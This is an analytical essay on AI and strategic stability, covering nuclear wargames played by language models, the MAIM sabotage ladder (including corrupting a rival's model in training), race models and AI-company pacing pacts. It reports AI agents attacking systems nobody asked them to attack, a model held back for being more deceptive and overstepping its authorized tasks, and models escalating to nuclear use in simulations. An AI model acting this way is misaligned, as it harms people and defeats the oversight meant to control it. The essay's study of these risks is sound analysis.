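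The 2026 assessments disagree on how much AI will change this. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, ten years would bring a century of progress. The United States plans twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went on patrol, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

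This shows how outdated a navy's plans could become, but it assumes that the speed of research is what limits sensing. If the limits are the physics of seawater or the cost of putting sensors across an ocean, faster research would help much less. The same research could also make submarines quieter. Pruet and colleagues avoid predictions and report that national security experts have no consensus.

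*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar split. Some analysts expect AI to expose submarines and mobile launchers, or to enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even an AI far cleverer than people would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

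Fearon's argument seems stronger for large arsenals in the next several years, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons to prevent retaliation. But the danger remains, since a government must act on what it fears the enemy can do. Navies keep their tracking methods secret, so a country cannot easily check whether its submarines are still hidden. Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI could make nuclear war more likely without killing anyone itself, if it made people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate".

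### Are automated responses the new timetables?

A government that doubts its submarines would survive an attack has a reason to prepare to retaliate faster. It might plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or let commanders in the field fire without asking. The main argument of the article on strategic stability is that the more confident nuclear states are that their forces would survive, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways.

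The Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent for automation without AI. Accounts of it differ, but most describe a network that looked for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to reach the general staff. If nobody answered, it gave local commanders the authority to launch and fired rockets that broadcast the order.

Warning systems can also be wrong. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite network reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged the alert a malfunction and reported it as one.

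Someone like Petrov can help by doubting a false alarm, but may fail to do so in a crisis. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm is real only about one time in a thousand. In a severe crisis, officers who put the chance of an attack at one in ten would judge the same alarm more than 90 per cent likely to be real. If they have overestimated the danger, they will put too much trust in the alarm, so human judgement is the weakest check on the machine in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most.

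AI could improve early-warning systems or make them worse. Engineers would have to train a program to recognize a nuclear attack mostly on simulated data, since there are no real examples. Officers who trust the program too much may also stop looking for its errors.

Military AI most resembles mobilization when planners decide in advance what will follow an alarm. A head of government could discover in a crisis that the armed forces had already set their software to respond to certain signals, as Bethmann discovered the plan to seize Liège.

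The analogy with 1914 fails on flexibility, because a computer can recalculate in minutes the kind of plan that Moltke refused to alter. AI might therefore give leaders the partial measures that the tsar's officers called impossible. An automatic system for retaliation can even reduce haste, because a leader who is sure that the country would strike back after being destroyed has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

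The comparison with 1914 also understates the time pressure on leaders. Mobilization took days, during which governments sent telegrams and changed their minds. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for checking a missile warning and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic gliders, which steer round radars, could cut that to less than ten minutes. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast have long allowed about as little time, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

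### What did language models do in simulated crises?

Some evidence of how AI systems might handle such moments comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

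Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from about thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model's side knew it was an accident.

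| What happened | Games, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 20 |
| At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 16 |
| At least one side reached all-out nuclear war | 3 |
| A model chose all-out nuclear war deliberately | 1 |

In the other two all-out wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. A forum post criticizing this rule has a title that begins *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, so they may also account for some of the crossings lower down the scale.

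No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be just a warning, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its matches against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it won six of its eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of all-out attack. This resembles the temptation in 1914 to strike before an opportunity passed, but the game's design explains some of it, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn, whereas a real government has to live with the consequences of its strike. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

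One scenario, First Strike Fear, closely resembles Schelling's problem. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game, Gemini launched everything by the fourth turn. In a different scenario, Claude described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply, so explaining the security dilemma did not reliably lead to restraint.

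The figure of 20 games in 21 may be less alarming than it sounds, because each game gave the players about 31 chances to use nuclear weapons. If every choice carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by a team from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of whole games. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and most of those choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

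The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

### Where does the escalation come from?

Ankit Panda, an expert on nuclear policy, and Andrew Reddie, who designs wargames, suspect that language models escalate in wargames because of the texts they were trained on. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that the classics of nuclear strategy, including works by Schelling and Jervis, dwell on threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Far fewer texts explain how to accept a defeat. Panda and Reddie also think it is a mistake to treat such games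 as evidence about crises between human leaders.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the rules of a wargame can lead AI models to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not know which difference mattered.

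If they are right about goals, the finding is only partly reassuring, because a general staff that consults an AI system will usually give it a goal, and in a crisis that goal may well be to win.

League and Dawson also ran games set in the Napoleonic wars, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history instead of reasoning about the situation would be a poor adviser in a new kind of crisis, and its behavior would be poor evidence of what a better model might do.

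### Would any government hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers calls the fear of AI launching missiles a distraction, arguing that political leaders think highly of their own judgement and would not surrender the most important decision of their lives. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. On this view, the agreement was easy because neither had ever considered anything else. A study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some promise of human control.

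This is convincing for the United States and China in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about a weaker state that is losing ground and fears that an attack would kill its leaders, and they cite Perimeter as a precedent.

A promise of human control also guarantees less than it seems to. Tsar Nicholas decided on mobilization himself in July 1914, but he chose from the options his officers had left him. An AI system could have similar influence by drafting the assessments and options that reach a president. Jensen and colleagues worry about this role, and the instability they found justifies the worry. A president who asks only once will not learn that the same system would have recommended something else on the next try.

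### Why might a state sabotage a rival's AI?

A state could also be tempted to attack a rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, made this the centre of a strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the possibility that AI will take over AI research. Ten thousand copies of a system that worked a hundred times as fast as a human researcher might speed up progress only tenfold, but that would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The first state to achieve this might gain a large enough lead to dominate its rivals militarily or economically. It might also lose control of the system. Either outcome would put its rivals in mortal danger, so they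 would act before they knew which one to expect.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state making an open bid for dominance should expect sabotage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists. They describe a ladder of measures:

1. spying on the rival's developers;
2. covert sabotage, for instance by corrupting a model while it is in training;
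3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. missile strikes on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

They doubt that anyone could protect a project against all of this. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They want governments to agree not to attempt such protection, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, making the escalation ladder public, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

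MAIM is a theory of preventive attack, and its threshold for striking is much like the earlier one. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project will give it a decisive lead if nobody interferes, *c* the loss from being dominated, *a* the harm to the attacker from carrying out sabotage, including retaliation, and *s* the share of the danger that sabotage removes. The expected loss is *qc* if a government waits and *a* + *q*(1 − *s*)*c* if it sabotages the project, so it does better to attack when *q* is greater than *a*/(*sc*). The numbers in the table are invented, with *c* set at 100.

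| Measure | Cost (*a*) | Danger removed (*s*) | Attack if the chance of a decisive lead exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Open cyberattack on a power plant | 12 | 50% | 24% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 50 | 80% | 62.5% |

A government could therefore find covert sabotage worthwhile even if it thought a rival was unlikely to gain a decisive lead. Missile strikes would be worthwhile only if it was almost certain that the rival would gain one. If the rival kept copies of its work at hidden sites, so that a strike removed only 40 per cent of the danger, missile strikes would not be worthwhile even if the lead were certain.

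### Can the attacker see the target and the moment?

A state considering a strike could find a large data centre on satellite photographs, but the photographs would not show what its chips are doing, and an important new method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. To learn more, the state would have to spy or inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would be enough to spy on most companies. That is plausible, but a government could know what a company is doing without knowing what the work will produce.

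The moment to strike is much less clear with AI than it was in October 1962, when photographs showed missiles that would soon be ready to fire. Progress in AI may include no such event. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels, in which no single step gives the leader control over a rival one step behind. The danger would come from a much larger lead, say level 30 against level 15. A government watching a rival advance this way would find no step that plainly justified a missile strike, but might fear that it was about to miss its last chance, since a late attack may fail.

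The most hopeful difference between sabotaging AI and launching a nuclear first strike is that sabotage can be repeated. A nuclear first strike rewards haste because it has to succeed on the first attempt, but a state that fails to corrupt one training run can try the next. Three independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about 66 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because the defender learns from each failure. Even so, a government that expects another opportunity next month has less reason to launch missiles today. Sabotage stops being repeatable if the rival's AI becomes good enough to keep saboteurs out, so the pressure to strike early would return near the end of the race.

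Under mutual assured destruction, a country with nuclear-armed submarines can wait because it could still retaliate after an enemy's attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country may lose the ability to carry out its threat once its rival's AI project succeeds, so waiting gets more dangerous as the rival gets closer.

The parallel with the 1972 treaty has another weakness. The treaty kept cities exposed, but countries don't launch missiles from cities. A data centre, however, may run the systems that attack other data centres. If both sides' centres are exposed, each side has a reason to disable the other's first to protect its own. Schelling had the same worry about bombers in 1958. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of retaliation would prevent such a first strike. It might, if each side kept a means of sabotage that did not depend on its own data centres.

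### Would states really fight over a data centre?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would make striking first look attractive. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to prevent. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

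The historical record is consistent with this. In the early nuclear age the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both as examples of how far fear can push people, but neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

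Rendall and colleagues do not think this settles the matter. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give China and the United States another reason to fight over the island.

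This seems a more likely path to war than a sudden strike on a data centre. Most historical cases of preventive thinking, including Germany's in 1914, became dangerous when a political crisis gave leaders an occasion to act. The doubts about preventive war are therefore fairly reassuring about missile strikes outside a crisis. They apply much less to covert sabotage, which takes few resources and which the victim may mistake for the start of a larger attack.

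### Does the first to build advanced AI win everything?

All of this depends on *q*, the chance of a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the capability levels to argue that *q* may be lower than people who want to race suppose.

Each advance at the frontier may be harder than the last, while followers can copy the leader. A company can train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model, and a government can steal a model outright. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, whose top level would stop the best-resourced states. Even a large lead in software might not translate into military power, because armies also need factories to produce weapons in quantity.

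The contrary argument is that AI could speed up research enough to turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader's AI speeds up research tenfold. The follower stays six months behind, but in that time the leader makes as much progress as would once have taken five years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen if AI keeps finding better methods and the gains do not run out, and they call it a key uncertainty.

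They also describe the race as its advocates see it, as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. They think racing is so dangerous that mutual racing should be worth only 1, but racing would still be the better choice whatever the rival did. That changes if a state is likely to lose control of its AI even when it races alone. If racing alone were worth only 2, the game would become a stag hunt, and restraint would be the better choice for a government that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back.

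Rendall and colleagues report that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race may help push China into one.

### Is the decisive lead another cult of the offensive?

An AI Frontiers article likens the generals' faith in attack in 1914 to the present belief that AI rewards whoever strikes first. It points out that Germany launched only 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 but still had a fleet worth fearing, and that China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Yet policymakers tend to talk about AI as if being second meant having nothing. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

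The two beliefs also serve the institutions that promote them. Belief in the offensive served the armies of 1914, and the prospect of a decisive lead helps AI companies argue against regulation and agencies ask for larger budgets. These interests are a reason to examine the belief in a decisive lead closely, but they do not make it false.

The belief in a decisive lead is harder to correct now than it was before 1914, because officers then had recent wars to learn from, while nobody has built a superintelligence or fought a war with one. AI Frontiers accepts that the fear of falling permanently behind may prove justified. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but a state cannot base its plans on it, because it would justify any precaution.

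The most direct evidence on whether a developer could gain a decisive lead would be the gap between leading and following developers, measured in capability as well as in months. If followers keep catching up as AI takes over more of the research, a decisive lead becomes less likely. If the gap grows even while followers copy and steal from the leaders, the fear of such a lead is better founded.

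Another open question is how long an advance in software takes to change what an army can do. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs the technology. He compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If absorbing an advance takes years, a lead of a few months matters less.

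Navies could test the claim about submarines by hunting their own boats with their best software, provided that civilians also saw the results.

Such evidence would do more to prevent open attacks than covert ones. With the invented numbers above, a government that lowered its estimate of *q* from 70 to 15 per cent would rule out missile strikes but still find covert sabotage worthwhile. A few AI companies also hold much of the evidence about how far apart developers are, and these companies compete with one another and have their own reasons to say that the race is close.

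## Do rival AI companies face a security dilemma?

AI companies hold much of the evidence about who is ahead, and their leaders have to act on it. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to a note by the writer Amee Vanderpool. Such pressure does not by itself show that the companies face a security dilemma. Carmakers do not face one, yet the president of General Motors said much the same in 1955, as a general might have in 1914.

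### What the analogy needs

States in a security dilemma have nobody above them to enforce an agreement. They may lose everything if a rival catches them unprepared, and they cannot be sure what the rival intends. AI companies differ from states on all three points, though not all of the differences are reassuring.

AI companies, unlike states, operate under governments that can enforce agreements between them. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, and a legislature can change the rules for every company at once. But legislatures move slowly, and antitrust law may discourage companies from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A pact to improve products more slowly might count as one, in which case the government might punish the companies instead of enforcing their pact.

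Companies also have less to lose than states. When a company fails, its investors lose their money and its staff find other jobs, often with a competitor. It can also sell itself or merge. Google trains models that compete with Anthropic's and also owns part of Anthropic, and no great powers had a similar arrangement in 1914. Jervis argued that restraint is easier for those who would lose less if caught unarmed, and by that reasoning companies should find it fairly easy.

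The comparison changes if the first company to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead, because losing could then be much worse than bankruptcy. But the economist Jason Furman thinks that being first will probably matter only in some areas, and that the risk of AI escaping control is a problem for everyone, as Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?*.

A company's motives are easier to read than a government's, since everyone knows that it wants customers and revenue, but how it balances speed against care is much harder to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these companies, and proposes that they publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that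 its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

### How racing teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

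Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams with an enmity of 1, *μ* is 2, and no team knows its own capability or any rival's. If one team cuts its precautions, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*, or 0.005. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains 0.005*s*. But the team wins one time in five, and the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster when it does, so it loses 0.002. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.4. All five teams choose that level, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

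The general formula is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Teams take less care when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, keeping *μ* at 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Five teams | Five teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
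| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can see when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of precaution depends on its lead over the second team, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. The leader can take precautions of up to Δ/*e*. If it took more, the second team would do better to drop some of its own precautions and overtake.

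In the model, adding teams or sharing information can sometimes reduce the danger. If skill matters much more than cutting corners (*μ* = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. If skill matters little (*μ* = 1), enmity is still 0.5 and two teams know only their own capability, telling each team the other's capability lowers the danger from 56 to 42 per cent.

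University of Chicago research reported in September 2026 points in the same general direction. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*, the research bears on how to encourage innovation while managing possibly catastrophic risks. The title's "can" seems right, since competition raises the danger in most, but not all, of the older model's cases.

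Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner. The teams in this race sign no contracts and have no customers to lose after an accident. Real companies release new models every few months, which gives them chances to reward and punish one another.

### Do companies fear the winner or want the prize?

The letter *e* can stand for lost profit or for fear of what a victorious rival would do. The race looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A believable promise that the winner will not abuse its position would reassure a company that is afraid. A company that wants the profit will slow down only for a share of it or under the threat of a penalty.

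Companies can share a prize more easily than states can. If a company owned half of its rival, it would lose only about half as much when the rival won. In the table, halving the enmity between five teams that know nothing about one another cuts the danger from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams, though competition authorities might object.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. None wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Strictly speaking, that is a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma played once, each company would race even if it were assured that the others would not.

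The evidence on which game the companies are playing is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. That gives each company a reason to race regardless of what the other does. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay its share sale. Delaying the sale is a sacrifice for OpenAI, so it is better evidence of a willingness to hold back than a speech would be.

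On balance, competition between AI companies looks more like a contest for a prize than a security dilemma. Unusually for such a contest, much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who are not competing. Reassurance between companies would not make them take those people into account, so it would not be enough even if their leaders trusted one another completely.

### Safety work in the place of defence

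Alex Ray tried to follow Jervis's framework more closely in a forum post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray replaced offence with capabilities, meaning the power to do strategically important things with AI, and defence with safety, meaning that the AI systems people control and use pose no catastrophic threat. Jervis's two variables then become which kind of work gives an organization an advantage and whether outsiders can tell which kind it is doing.

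| | Capabilities work gives the advantage | Safety work gives the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell which work a company does** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but companies can reach a peaceful balance |
| **Outsiders can tell** | No security dilemma, and rivals get a warning in time to negotiate | Doubly stable |

Ray thinks AI developers are in the doubly dangerous world if the analogy fits. Safety and capabilities research may use very similar methods and experiments, so an outsider who saw the work might not know what it was for. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. This overlap also limits what a company can prove by publishing how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

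Ray also had doubts, calling the analogy weak and the result not really a valuable strategic insight. Ray found it hard to imagine safety work bringing a real advantage, because recruits, partners and public support may go to a company that only seems careful.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that a fortress protects the state that builds it whatever its neighbours do, while a company's safety work mostly prevents harm from its own models and does little to protect it from a rival's. A careful company is therefore worse off than a state that builds only defences, because it pays for precautions that benefit everyone and remains exposed to everyone else's mistakes.

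Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes companies can nevertheless benefit from safety. He calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts Anthropic's strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that this draws others into both races. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up.

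### Rivals call for restraint

Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published by Axios on 9 September, reported OpenAI's worries about the race. Three days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

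The essay's three-step plan contains only one firm commitment:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
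3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies could keep training models under pacing, but Amodei wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day, and Martin reports that OpenAI, Google and Musk's company all agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, did not want to join such a pact, according to Hoffman's *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (2026), which compares the pact to the cartel of oil exporters. A company outside a cartel can gain from the restraint of those inside it, so one large holdout can unravel the agreement.

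Critics questioned the motives behind the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A leader gains if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. But in the race model a secure lead also lets the leader take more precautions, so self-interest does not show that the proposal is bad, though it is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace.

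The doubt about competition law reached court within a week. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They allege an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They rely on public statements rather than leaked documents, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their deal.

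Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. If they won their injunction, a court could forbid the companies from exercising the kind of restraint that no court could impose on states.

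Amodei's one firm commitment was under way by 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

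Companies can use a kind of inspection that is much harder for states to accept. An inspector such as METR can see a company's secrets under a contract not to pass them on, and a court can enforce that contract. But a rival learns only what is in the published version of the inspector's report, and has to trust METR for the rest.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Two weeks after Altman backed a slowdown, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

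OpenAI's decision not to release the model shows that a company in a close race can choose to hold back, even without a binding agreement. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold a deceptive model, which is a bad product and exposes its maker to lawsuits. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company that shelves a product can still study it and train the next one, and Amodei was worried about the speed of that work. OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

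### Can perplexity serve as a limit?

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say AI needs to be looked at from commercial, national and human points of view. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

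Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure for such a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). If it always gave the correct one a probability of a quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a company would promise not to train a model below some figure until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

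Pachocki published OpenAI's own record, although it gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. He writes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) doubts that the measure can serve as a limit by itself. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that the measure therefore misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Similarly,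 after the 1922 treaty limited battleships, navies built more and larger cruisers.

Publishing perplexity also shows companies how close their rivals are, which makes them less careful in most of the race model's cases. Armstrong and colleagues recommended secrecy in such cases, but noted that it makes agreements harder to reach. Companies can escape the race that the model describes if they use the published figures to agree on a limit and check that it is kept. Without a limit, publication only shows them how close the race is, and on 4 December the limits were still a proposal.

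### State laws as enforcers

A law can make racing less attractive by changing the payoffs. Suppose a regulator imposed a fine of 1.5 for arming in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Arming alone would then bring 3.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Restraint would be the better choice for a side that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back. A fine of 0.5 would not change either side's choice.

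By late 2026 three American states had passed laws on large developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
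| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators is voluntary, so the company could end it if it became inconvenient. Requiring audits of every large developer would also reassure each one about the others.

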